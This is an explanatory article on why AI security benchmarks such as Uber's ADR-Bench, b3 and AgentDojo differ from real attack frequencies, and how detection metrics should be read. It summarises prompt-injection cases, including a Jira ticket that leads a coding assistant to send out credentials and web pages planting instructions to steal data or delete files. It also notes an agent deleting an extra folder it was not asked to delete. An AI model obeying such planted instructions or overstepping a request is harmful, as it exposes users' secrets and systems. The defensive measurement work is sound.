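# Why AI security benchmarks do not match the frequency of real attacks, and what their scores mean in deployment

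## What do a security benchmark and an incidence rate each measure?

An AI security benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases, some or all of them attacks, that researchers run against an AI system or the software that guards it. Its score might be the share of attacks that worked or the share that the guard software detected. An incidence rate comes from real use and is the number of new events of a given kind per unit of exposure, such as credential leaks per 10,000 sessions. A benchmark score describes what happens once an attack is under way, while an incidence rate describes how often that situation arises, so neither can be calculated from the other.

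Many security benchmarks are coverage benchmarks, built to include many kinds of attack regardless of how often each occurs in real use. Uber has published both a coverage benchmark and production results for its ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) system. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADR* that the benchmark is "not intended to mirror the true incidence rates" of incidents at the company. Most of them work or interned at Uber, so they are evaluating their own system, but few other organisations have published both kinds of evidence together.

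### Agents, tools and sessions

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a working definition of an AI agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Such a system must have at least one generative AI model and surrounding software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model tools so it can choose and carry out actions by itself. A tool is any function the software lets the model call, such as reading a file, running a command, querying a database, or sending an email. The model requests a call, the software executes it and returns the output to the model as more text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Many companies connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024.

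A session is one complete run of this kind, including its prompts, tool calls and results. The documentation for Uber's ADR Sensor, the logging component of ADR, includes a sample record in which a developer asks for help with a bug and the assistant replies that it will look at the code. The record then lists a call to a file-reading tool, its argument (main.py), the text it returned and a status of "success". Working sessions are longer, and tasks in ADR-Bench, Uber's benchmark, average 28.5 tool calls.

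The loop is also the weak point, because outside text reaches the model through the same channel as everything else it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the system will read, to divert it from the user's task. The documentation for *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a test codebase from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term agent hijacking when such instructions cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Li and colleagues re-enacted a publicly known example. A malicious email automatically creates a ticket containing hidden instructions in Jira, a work-tracking tool. An employee's coding assistant later retrieves the ticket, reads local configuration files and sends the credentials it finds to an outside address.

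### Does the attack work?

Some benchmarks test whether attacks succeed against a system, usually by measuring the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and left no clue in its final reply to the user. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and the rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover all attempts in the competition (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*). They don't measure the share of agents in use that someone has hijacked, or the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, which is higher because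 a failed attempt takes little effort and the attacker can try again.

Other researchers use the term "attack success rate" for a different measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines jailbreaking, where a tester tries to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The paper points out that attack success rates in this field give the share of *goals* met, and that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the 392 tries that one jailbreaking method used give a 98% chance of at least one success.

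The effect is large in practice too. Chu and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, each sent once with no trick added. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain prompts 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and counted a prompt as a success if any reply complied, the rate rose to 83%.

A person or program also has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and this judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is the judge's hit rate times α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures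 as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%.

### Does the detector notice?

A detector is any rule, classifier or language model that decides whether to flag a session or an action. Testing one requires harmless cases as well as attacks. Suppose a tester runs 100 attack sessions and 100 benign ones:

| | Attack sessions | Benign sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1 | 91 |
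| Not flagged | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses, 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that the detector flags, 1 of 100, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are attacks, 90 of 91, or 98.9%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one column of the table, so both should stay about the same if the tester adds more benign sessions of the same sort. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on the tester's decision to include as many attacks as benign sessions. The F1 score, a common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it also depends on that decision.

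People confuse these measures. Uber also runs a filter that scans prompts for passwords and keys before they leave an employee's machine. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 unique credentials it flagged were real, a precision of 97.2%. The trade article *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?* misreported this as the software blocking 97.2% of the secrets about to leave the laptop. The share of secrets blocked is recall, which can't be calculated from the 212 flagged credentials because they don't include the secrets the filter missed.

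Many detectors produce a graded score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a session is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless sessions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) stress in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are. This makes it useful for comparing detectors across test sets, but much less useful to a team deciding how many analysts to hire, because that team has to pick one threshold and handle the alerts it produces.

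### Prevalence, mix and incidence

Attack prevalence is the share of examined sessions that contain an attack. It is 50% in the table above and 13.9% in ADR-Bench (42 of 302 tasks). Attack mix is the share of attacks that belong to each kind. A deployment can match a benchmark in one and differ in the other, and a difference in prevalence has different consequences from a difference in mix.

Suppose the 100 attacks in the table were 50 prompt injections, all flagged, and 50 credential thefts, of which the detector flagged 40. If the attacks were instead 10 injections and 90 thefts, still alongside 100 benign sessions, the detector should flag all 10 injections and about 72 of the thefts. Recall would drop from 90% to 82%, although the detector and the prevalence of attacks are unchanged. Precision would hardly change, since 82 of the 83 flagged sessions (98.8%) would be attacks. Changing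 prevalence while keeping the mix of attacks constant changes precision but not recall. Abbasi and colleagues also vary the mix of benign sessions separately from prevalence, since some harmless sessions look far more like attacks than others.

Incidence is similar to prevalence but counts events instead of affected sessions. If an agent leaks three credentials in one session, that is one affected session for prevalence but may be three events for incidence. One poisoned document that hijacks thirty sessions could count as thirty events or one, depending on the log keeper's rules.

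### Attempts, successes and harms

The word "attack" can mean an attempt or a success, and the choice greatly changes the measured prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues sorted recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, into 392 benign runs with no attack, 2,294 compromised runs in which the attacker reached the goal, and 4,987 runs in which the attack failed. Prevalence in these recordings is 95% if every attempt counts as an attack. It is 30% if only compromised runs count and failed attempts are grouped with the benign runs, and 85% if failed attempts are excluded.

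The same choice determines whether a detector is wrong to flag a failed injection. Abbasi and colleagues labelled failed attacks as negatives when training their detectors, which is reasonable if the aim is to find hijacked sessions. But a security team might well want to know about failed attacks too.

Attack success is only a proxy for harm. Nobody loses anything when an agent in a test environment leaks a fake password, while in a real company the damage depends on whether the password still works and who receives it. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Alongside adversarial attacks and planted backdoors, CAISI lists the risk that an uncompromised model behaves in ways that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. *ADR* (Hu, 2026), a set of conference slides on the Uber system, describes an agent that a user asks to delete folder A and that also deletes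 a folder named "A B". An incident log should include this case, but neither the attack success rate nor an attack detector's recall measures it.

### Counting actions, sessions and alerts

A detector can judge single actions while its operators count sessions. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor uses a language model to examine each step, and one flagged step flags the whole session. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, would flag about a quarter of harmless sessions with 28 steps. Judging steps in isolation can also miss attacks. State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026) reports Uber's view that the whole workflow is the proper unit, because an attack can consist of linked steps that each look reasonable alone.

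Alerts are a third unit. In the production results for ADR, an alert is a session that the system sends for human review. Li and colleagues report that analysts labelled 49% of alerts false positives. The false-positive rate is a different figure because it divides the number of false positives by the number of all harmless sessions, which vastly outnumber alerts.

The number of sessions is also uncertain. Li and colleagues put Uber's volume at over 10,000 sessions a day, while Hu puts it at more than 200,000 a day in 2026. The company's chief technology officer gave a figure of more than 50,000, according to State of AI in August 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports fewer than 9,000 agent "executions" a day. Rapid growth probably explains part of the spread, and different definitions of a run may explain more. The choice of figure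 changes the incidence rate, since ten leaks a day are 2 per 10,000 sessions on the officer's figure and 0.5 on Hu's.

### How ADR works

Conventional security software on a laptop records that a program wrote a file or opened a network connection, but not what the user had asked for, so a credential theft can look like an ordinary configuration change. Once an hour, the ADR sensor reads the local logs of coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code and links the entries into sessions. Each session includes the user's prompt, the agent's intermediate reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the installed tools and packages. If the user asked for a summary of a ticket and the agent read private keys and contacted an outside server, the mismatch is visible in the record. Because it runs hourly, this part of ADR finds incidents after the fact. Separate components, such as the password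 filter, handle blocking.

Tier 1 of the detector screens everything the sensor collects, using a language model with a short, fixed prompt. It looks for signs such as typical injection phrases, requests that touch credentials or permissions, and risky combinations of individually harmless steps. It is instructed to escalate unclear cases, so that only clearly benign activity stops there.

Tier 2 is itself an agent, with access to company context. For each case, it chooses whether to read a tool's source code to see what the tool really does, look up known attack techniques, or check actions against company policy. Having two tiers saves money and time. On ADR-Bench, triage alone settled 40.7% of the tasks, in 2.3 seconds on average, while tasks that went on to Tier 2 took 29.7 seconds. Despite the cautious rule, Tier 1 evidently cleared some attacks because they looked benign. When Li and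 colleagues removed triage and sent every task to Tier 2, recall rose from 67% to about 80%, and false positives rose from zero to two.

An offline component, the Explorer, generates new attack variants before deployment, tries them in isolated environments and adds the useful ones to the reference material for Tier 2. According to the repository for Uber's *ADR*, the public release includes the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, but not the Explorer or the prevention component.

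Human analysts review and label each session that the tiers pass on to them, and Uber's production percentages come from those labels. The analysts never see attacks that Tier 1 or Tier 2 cleared, so their labels can be used to measure how precise the alerts are but not how many attacks were missed.

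## Why do benchmarks cover attack types instead of copying real traffic?

A tester who plants attacks in a test set can count the ones a detector misses, which Uber's analysts can't do with live sessions. The tester must choose which attacks to plant and how many of each. One option is to include each kind as often as it occurs in real traffic. Designers of coverage benchmarks instead try to include every kind they can list. They have several reasons, some stronger than others.

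### Rare attacks would be missing

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and one kind of attack occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. The company can expect one such attack every ten days and needs about 300 days to collect 30 examples. Even then, if a detector flags 24 of the 30, its measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%.

The problem is worse in a test set the size of ADR-Bench. A random sample of 302 sessions from this traffic would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one example. If attacks of all kinds together occurred in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, the sample would still have a 74% chance of containing no attacks, and recall can't be calculated without any.

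This argument is weaker for systems with heavy traffic. At the more than 200,000 sessions a day that Hu gives for Uber in 2026, the same 30 examples would arrive in about 15 days. At any volume, though, the calculation holds only if someone notices every attack. Companies mostly learn of an attack because a detector flagged it or because it caused damage. A collection of real attacks therefore over-represents those that existing tools already catch, and a similar detector tested on it will look better than it is.

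### Harm does not follow frequency

Some rare attacks do far more damage than common ones. The expected harm from attacks that a detector misses is a sum over the kinds of attack:

expected harm = Σₖ fₖ × mₖ × dₖ

Here fₖ is the frequency of kind k, mₖ is the share of those attacks that the detector misses, and dₖ is the average damage from a missed one. With invented figures for a million sessions:

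| Kind of incident | Number | Miss rate | Damage per miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | 200 | 10% | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 20% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Compromised tool supplier | 1 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

The compromised supplier accounts for less than 0.5% of the incidents but 86% of the expected harm. Halving the miss rate for this attack would save $250,000 but raise overall recall only from 88.9% to 89.0%. Halving the miss rate for leaked credentials would save $20,000 and raise overall recall to 93.4%. A team that tuned its detector to score well on a copy of real traffic would therefore work on leaked credentials.

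Frequency alone is a bad weight by this argument, but the weights in a coverage benchmark aren't necessarily good either. A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of attack gives each kind equal influence on the total score, and that equal weighting is also a guess. If a compromised supplier cost $20,000 instead of a million, its row would be the smallest in the table. Damage is also hard to estimate for kinds of attack that have happened once or never. A coverage benchmark can provide a separate miss rate for each kind, which a company can multiply by its own estimates of frequency and damage. The company would also have to add the cost of false alarms, which the formula leaves out.

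### Attackers change what they do

How often an attack occurs depends partly on the defences against it. If a company blocks one kind of attack, attackers have a reason to try another, so last year's log does not reliably predict next year's attacks. New tools also make new kinds of attack possible. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80–90% of a multi-stage intrusion. This was the first documented large-scale case of its kind, so a benchmark that copied the attack frequencies documented a year earlier would have omitted it.

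The argument from adaptation covers only part of a security team's work, because some incidents are accidents. An employee who pastes a password into a prompt isn't trying to get past the detector. At Uber, the most frequent confirmed incidents were exposed credentials, which Li and colleagues describe as inadvertent. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to such mistakes until the company changes its tools or rules.

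The attacks in coverage benchmarks are also fixed, which limits what their scores show. A success rate of zero on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a system would resist attacks outside that set. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) criticises static attack collections for lacking adaptiveness. Its benchmark, b3, uses new attacks gathered through a public game in which people tried to manipulate AI applications. But those attacks are now a fixed set too, so newer models are tested on attacks that players wrote against older ones.

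Uber tries to keep up with new attacks using its Explorer, which scores each attack variant it generates as F = ε × σ × τ^α, where ε measures how far the attack gets, σ how harmless it looks and τ how much damage it could do. Li and colleagues set α to 1.2, so doubling the potential damage multiplies the score by 2.3, while doubling ε or σ only doubles it. The score does not account for how often an attack occurs. The Explorer then uses the highest-scoring variants to generate the next round. But the search starts from known attacks and changes or combines them, so it may well miss a very different kind of attack.

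Another approach is to use automated attackers that adjust their strategy to the model's answers, as in one evaluation OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. This is closer to what a persistent attacker does, although the result still depends on how good the automated attacker is.

### Engineers need to know which attacks get through

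Engineers can see what to repair from results for each kind of attack, but not from a single recall figure. On ADR-Bench, for example, ADR caught all five attacks that bypass security controls but only one of the five that abuse permissions. A copy of real traffic would have too few examples of most kinds of attack for a comparison like this, or none.

ADR-Bench also has few examples of each kind of attack. Its 42 malicious tasks cover 17 techniques, an average of about 2.5 each. Even in a test with five examples, a detector that catches only 60% of attacks of one kind will catch all five about 8% of the time. Engineers can use results from so few examples to decide where to look first, but they need more test cases for a technique before they can conclude much about it.

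Bazinska and colleagues narrow the test further, to a "threat snapshot", a single moment in an agent's work at which an attack could take effect. In one of their examples, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules that an attacker has altered so that the assistant will add a malicious package. The snapshot contains everything the model would see at that moment, the place where the attack text goes, and a rule for scoring the reply. Each of the ten applications in their b3 benchmark comes in three versions. The first has minimal security instructions, the second has stricter ones and, where relevant, more harmless material around the attack, and the third adds a check in which the same model judges the exchange. Comparing the versions shows which of these measures helps. Because the test ends with the model's output, the score doesn't reflect whether other software would have refused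 the malicious action.

False positives can also have different causes. Azarafrooz's benchmark separates plainly benign scenarios from benign ones that resemble attacks, with a false-positive rate for each group. In a random sample of traffic, the plainly benign cases would probably far outnumber the ones that resemble attacks.

### Real logs are private and slow to label

Few companies would give outside researchers their original agent logs, because the logs contain employees' prompts, company files and sometimes working passwords. Uber keeps its logs for 13 months, redacts secrets where it can, and lets only security staff see them. Before releasing ADR-Bench, Li and colleagues removed company identifiers and sensitive content or replaced them with safe stand-ins.

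Labelling real traffic is the other obstacle. To find 30 examples of an attack that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions, analysts would have to read about three million sessions. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours. Reading only those that were flagged takes far less time, but it misses any attacks that weren't flagged, and there can still be too many flagged sessions to review. At Uber, there were soon more alerts about credentials alone than analysts could review by hand.

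Privacy explains why public benchmarks don't copy real traffic. It is a weaker explanation for companies' internal tests, since a company can test a detector on its own logs without publishing them. Labelling real traffic is a difficulty for both public benchmarks and internal tests.

### How Uber built ADR-Bench

Li and colleagues began by compiling a list of threats. They drew on public frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems), published incidents, security companies' research, and Uber's own logs and conversations with red-team experts, who attack systems to test them. The list has 17 attack techniques grouped under five tactics, which are the attacker's goals. The benchmark has at least one malicious task for every technique.

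| Tactic | Techniques | Malicious tasks | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access and execution | 6 | 19 | Indirect prompt injection |
| Permission abuse | 2 | 5 | Agent identity spoofing |
| Security control bypass | 3 | 5 | Collusion between malicious agents |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | 4 | 9 | Data poisoning |
| Operational impact | 2 | 4 | Resource exhaustion |
| Total | 17 | 42 | |

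In some of the 42 tasks, the agent breaks company policy by doing something that isn't malicious in itself, so these tasks are not attacks in the usual sense. The other 260 tasks are benign. Some come from earlier benchmarks, and the researchers used GPT-4 to generate the rest by asking it to adapt existing tasks to other business activities. So the benign tasks aren't a sample of Uber's traffic either. All the tasks run in a simulated environment of 133 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent. The servers offer 729 tools in total, and about 19% of the servers are malicious.

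Li and colleagues compare ADR-Bench with Uber's production results and state that the benchmark does not mirror how often attacks really occur. They describe its purpose as systematic evaluation across a broad set of tactics, techniques and benign workflows. In production, they write, leaks of credentials and other data are relatively common and other kinds of attack are exceedingly rare. The benchmark reflects this difference, as none of its 17 techniques is an employee accidentally sharing a password.

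The ADR-Bench paper describes its 13.9% share of malicious tasks as "realistic enterprise class imbalance", which is hard to accept as a claim about how often attacks occur. At that rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would face about 1,390 attacks daily, yet the paper itself calls malicious events extremely rare. The share is closer to reality than in the AgentDojo test that the researchers also ran, where 38 of 93 tasks (41%) were malicious, but it is still a design choice.

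Li and colleagues also report that ADR-Bench covers all 17 techniques on their list, while eight earlier benchmarks each cover between three and six. They drew up the list and then wrote tasks for every entry, so full coverage was guaranteed, and a different list might rank the benchmarks differently.

### Tests chosen for difficulty

Designers also select test cases for difficulty, so even a benchmark drawn from real traffic can give a misleading picture of how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI took the conversations in its "Production Benchmarks" for Astra from real use, but chose challenging ones, built around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. It warns in the system card that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic," and attaches a similar warning to its tests of how the model treats users under 18. OpenAI used the same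 sentence about error rates in its system card for GPT-5.6.

Selecting difficult cases is useful because a random sample of requests will hardly distinguish two models that both handle nearly every ordinary request correctly. OpenAI introduced these benchmarks because its models had come close to the maximum score on the older ones.

However, the selection of prompts affects comparisons between models. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Some of Astra's lead on this test may come from the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had no part in producing Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the test, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

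The b3 benchmark used even stricter selection. According to Lakera, the security company that built it with the UK AI Security Institute, players of a game made over 194,000 attack attempts, of which 10,900 succeeded. The company kept roughly 200 attacks, about 0.1% of all attempts. The benchmark therefore doesn't preserve the original frequencies of attacks, which reflected how people played the game, not real traffic.

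Azarafrooz explains the consequences of such choices more plainly than most designers. He writes that a score on his benchmark doesn't support claims about absolute rates on production traffic or about threats outside the benchmark's categories.

### Do the benchmarks cover the attacks?

Benchmark designers who give up realistic frequencies for coverage should at least achieve coverage. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers on language model security from a public database and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks on models in use, leaving out attacks that interfere with training. They merged duplicates and sorted the remaining 2,521 attacks into a taxonomy of 507 types. No paper in the collection mentions an example of 106 of these types, which the researchers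 added from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

They then placed the types in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's targets and six columns for the defences that an attack gets past. For example, "persuasion" stands for attacks that overcome a model's safety training, and "obfuscation" for attacks that get past input filters. The numbers below are counts of attack types, and a tick marks a cell that at least one of three main benchmarks tests, fully or in part.

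| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 ✓ | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 ✓ | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, covers the four ticked cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover the same two cells in the indirect-injection column. Three more benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues examined add no cells.

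Coverage is much higher when counted by type instead of by cell, because about 80% of the 507 types are in the six cells with ticks. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that a cell with few types may be one that researchers have neglected, and that its threats may be just as serious. Their objection is fair, but treating all 24 cells as equally important is also arbitrary. For instance, attacks on model internals require access to the model's inner workings, which someone attacking a company that rents its model over the internet will often lack. The 80% figure also overstates the benchmarks' coverage. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, while the four cells it touches contain 364 types, so most of those types probably have no test of their own.

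InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test information theft through indirect injection, but that cell of the taxonomy contains no attacks. Iyer and colleagues attribute this gap to the limits of their collection, so an empty cell doesn't mean that no such attacks occur. Their classification is otherwise fairly sound, since human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 decisions correct. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same cell for 80.5% of those 200 attacks. Errors in classifying attacks don't affect the figure of six cells, because the researchers assigned the benchmarks to cells by hand.

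The most striking gap is service disruption, where an attacker makes a system slow, expensive or useless, which none of the six benchmarks tests. Iyer and colleagues say this is because the benchmarks measure whether a model's output is harmful or its action unauthorised. One published attack made models produce up to 46 times as many tokens, the word fragments providers charge for, while the answers stayed correct. A test that checks only the answers would miss such an attack. To detect it, a benchmark would also have to record costs and response times.

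This gap is narrower than it appears in the audit, which did not include ADR-Bench or b3. ADR-Bench has four tasks under operational impact, a tactic that comprises resource exhaustion and denial of service. In b3, Bazinska and colleagues include denial of service among their six categories of attack objective, and one of their ten applications tests for it. Still, four tasks and one application are little testing for a whole class of threats.

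Judging coverage against published papers is also a problem because the mix of attacks in the literature matches neither the threats a company faces nor the incidents it records. Attacks that bypass a model's safety training make up 74% of the types in the taxonomy and 84% of the mentions in papers, whereas Uber's confirmed incidents were mostly exposed credentials. Researchers have reason to study attacks that are new and easy to test with a prompt, which excludes leaked passwords. The proportions also change with research interests. Safety-bypass attacks fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while the hijacking of systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%.

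Even the number of types depends on how finely they are divided. In the taxonomy, 60 types each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and one contains 126. The choice of papers seems to matter less. Iyer and colleagues checked the references of an independent survey and found that their own collection included only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers. But the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection had cited them.

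A benchmark could fill every cell of this grid and still omit an attack that happens every week. ADR-Bench is less prone to this because its list of techniques came partly from Uber's own logs. The rest came from published incidents and research, which are subject to the same fashions.

### The case for sampling real traffic

A random sample of sessions can show things that a coverage benchmark can't, such as how many alerts to expect tomorrow or how often an agent fails in ordinary work. Nobody has to list the possible failures in advance. The sample also includes harmless sessions that a designer would be unlikely to invent, like the long sessions over large codebases that caused many of Uber's false alarms.

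Developers do run tests based on real traffic. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from actual work, this result is better evidence of how the models behave in everyday use at OpenAI than a score on selected hard cases would be. But the simulation measured the models' own misbehaviour, and a company's internal tasks are unlikely to contain many attacks from outsiders.

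Even a sample this large gives little information about rare events. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 58% chance of not appearing in 54,000. If a tester saw no failures of a given kind in 54,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 sessions a day, that would be roughly one failure every two days. A bigger sample would lower this limit but take more work to label, and it would still include only the attacks that people were making when the logs were recorded.

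Testers can cover attack types and also copy real traffic. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested that model on the hardest cases and then on a "production-like distribution" of user traffic. A tester can also include extra examples of rare attacks, then weight the results by how common each type is. Pollsters do this when they interview extra members of a small group, but they can get the group's true size from a census, and security teams have no comparable count of attacks on AI agents.

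## How often do different attacks occur in real deployments?

Nobody has counted all attacks on AI agents, but several organisations have published partial counts. Some cover leaked passwords or unusual activity inside one company, and others cover instructions hidden in web pages, résumés or emailed links. The largest collection of incidents comes from public databases. Each count uses its own denominator and its own definition of an event, and the totals depend heavily on both.

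### Leaked credentials at Uber

ADR had run at Uber for more than ten months when Li and colleagues reported their production results. It covered over 7,200 company MacBooks and processed over 10,000 sessions a day. It had found hundreds of serious credential exposures, in which passwords, access keys or similar secrets, spanning 26 categories, accidentally left the company's network.

Li and colleagues say that leaks are relatively common and other attacks exceedingly rare, but they give no counts for these categories or any other kind of incident. Their figures do allow a rough estimate of how often credentials are exposed. Ten months at 10,000 sessions a day is about 3 million sessions, so 200 to 900 exposures would be 0.7 to 3 per 10,000 sessions. Use of ADR grew over the period, so the real number of sessions was probably smaller and the rate higher.

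Uber's password filter provides a second estimate. It flagged 206 real credentials in "hundreds of thousands" of sessions, which is the only count Li and colleagues give. The rate was about 2 per 10,000 sessions if there were 900,000 sessions, and about 10 per 10,000 if there were 200,000.

This second estimate is probably too low. It counts unique credentials, so a key that an employee pasted into ten sessions counts once. The filter also checks for known formats and random-looking strings, so it will tend to miss passwords made of ordinary words. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since the first counts secrets that got out and the second counts secrets the filter caught before they did. But both suggest that Uber had at least one leak, and perhaps several, per 10,000 sessions. Uber introduced the filter because of the leaks it had already found, so its rate of actual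 exposures should have fallen since then.

There isn't enough information to estimate even roughly how often deliberate attacks occur. Li and colleagues describe two multi-stage attacks that ADR caught, and both were exercises. One was the re-enacted Jira attack. The other was part of an internal security contest. The attacker gave an assistant a custom tool for running commands, then told it to download and run a program, claiming this was to test a sandbox. Uber's own security testers also caused most of the 17% of alerts that analysts labelled real but not malicious.

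It is hard to tell how rare these attacks really are, because ADR may have missed some. ADR detected all 38 attacks in its AgentDojo test, so it would probably have detected crude prompt injections if they were common at Uber. But it detected only one of the five ADR-Bench tasks involving permission abuse, and could easily have missed such attacks in production too. Leaked credentials are easier to detect because many have a fixed format that a simple program can recognise.

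Differences in detection rates distort the recorded attack mix. Suppose a company has 100 credential leaks and 20 cases of permission abuse in a year, and its detector catches 95% of the leaks and 20% of the abuse. Its log will contain 95 leaks and 4 cases of abuse, so leaks will make up 96% of the recorded incidents, although they were 83% of the real ones.

Uber's mix also depends on which agents the sensor monitors. These agents are coding assistants on employees' laptops, and developers handle many passwords and keys. An agent that answers email from the public would probably encounter more planted instructions and fewer secrets.

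### Alerts at Salesforce

Salesforce has published figures from a much larger system, but they count alerts rather than attacks. Two members of its security operations centre gave a conference talk in March 2026 about Agentforce, a platform on which Salesforce and its customers build agents. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a set of notes on the talk, the team monitors 55,000 organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day. About 1.8 million daily prompts lead to fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation.

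The notes describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 60,000 to 1, which would be right only if every alert were an attack and every other prompt were harmless. The team was still working on a way to record whether each alert was correct. Thirty alerts could therefore mean anywhere from zero to thirty attacks, and nobody knows how many attacks caused no alert.

Salesforce can't read the prompts because they are customers' data. Its detector instead compares how an agent accesses data with the normal behaviour of the user, agent and organisation. It might flag an agent that suddenly reads a whole database, or fields it has never read before. An attacker who got an agent to misuse the records it reads every day would be much harder to notice. The detector has no history for new agents, so it produces extra alerts during roughly their first 14 days.

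The number of alerts also depends partly on how the detector is tuned. The speakers recommended tuning a detector to produce the desired volume of alerts, so the figure of 30 may reflect how many cases analysts can investigate as much as how many attacks occur.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers can look for attacks on the public web without access to any company's logs. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the English-speaking web. Each monthly snapshot has 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. The archive leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying.

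Google's researchers first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used the company's Gemini model to classify the purpose of each passage and judge whether it belonged in the surrounding text. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the text that the first search found was harmless, much of it in research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. The method misses instructions with unusual wording.

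Most of the instructions that remained fell into these categories:

| Category | What the instruction tells an AI system to do |
|---|---|
| Prank | Change its tone, for example by tweeting like a bird |
| Guidance | Add relevant context to its summary of the page |
| Search promotion | Recommend this business over others |
| Deterrence | Leave the site, or open a page that never finishes loading |
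| Data theft | Send out private information |
| Destruction | Delete all the files on the user's machine |

Google labels only data theft and destruction as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and most of the instructions in both categories seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

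Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the category could have grown from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain 50% more malicious pages than one of 2 billion even if malicious pages made up the same share of both. Google thinks the rise reflects growing interest among attackers, which is plausible, but a change over three months is weak evidence of a long-term trend.

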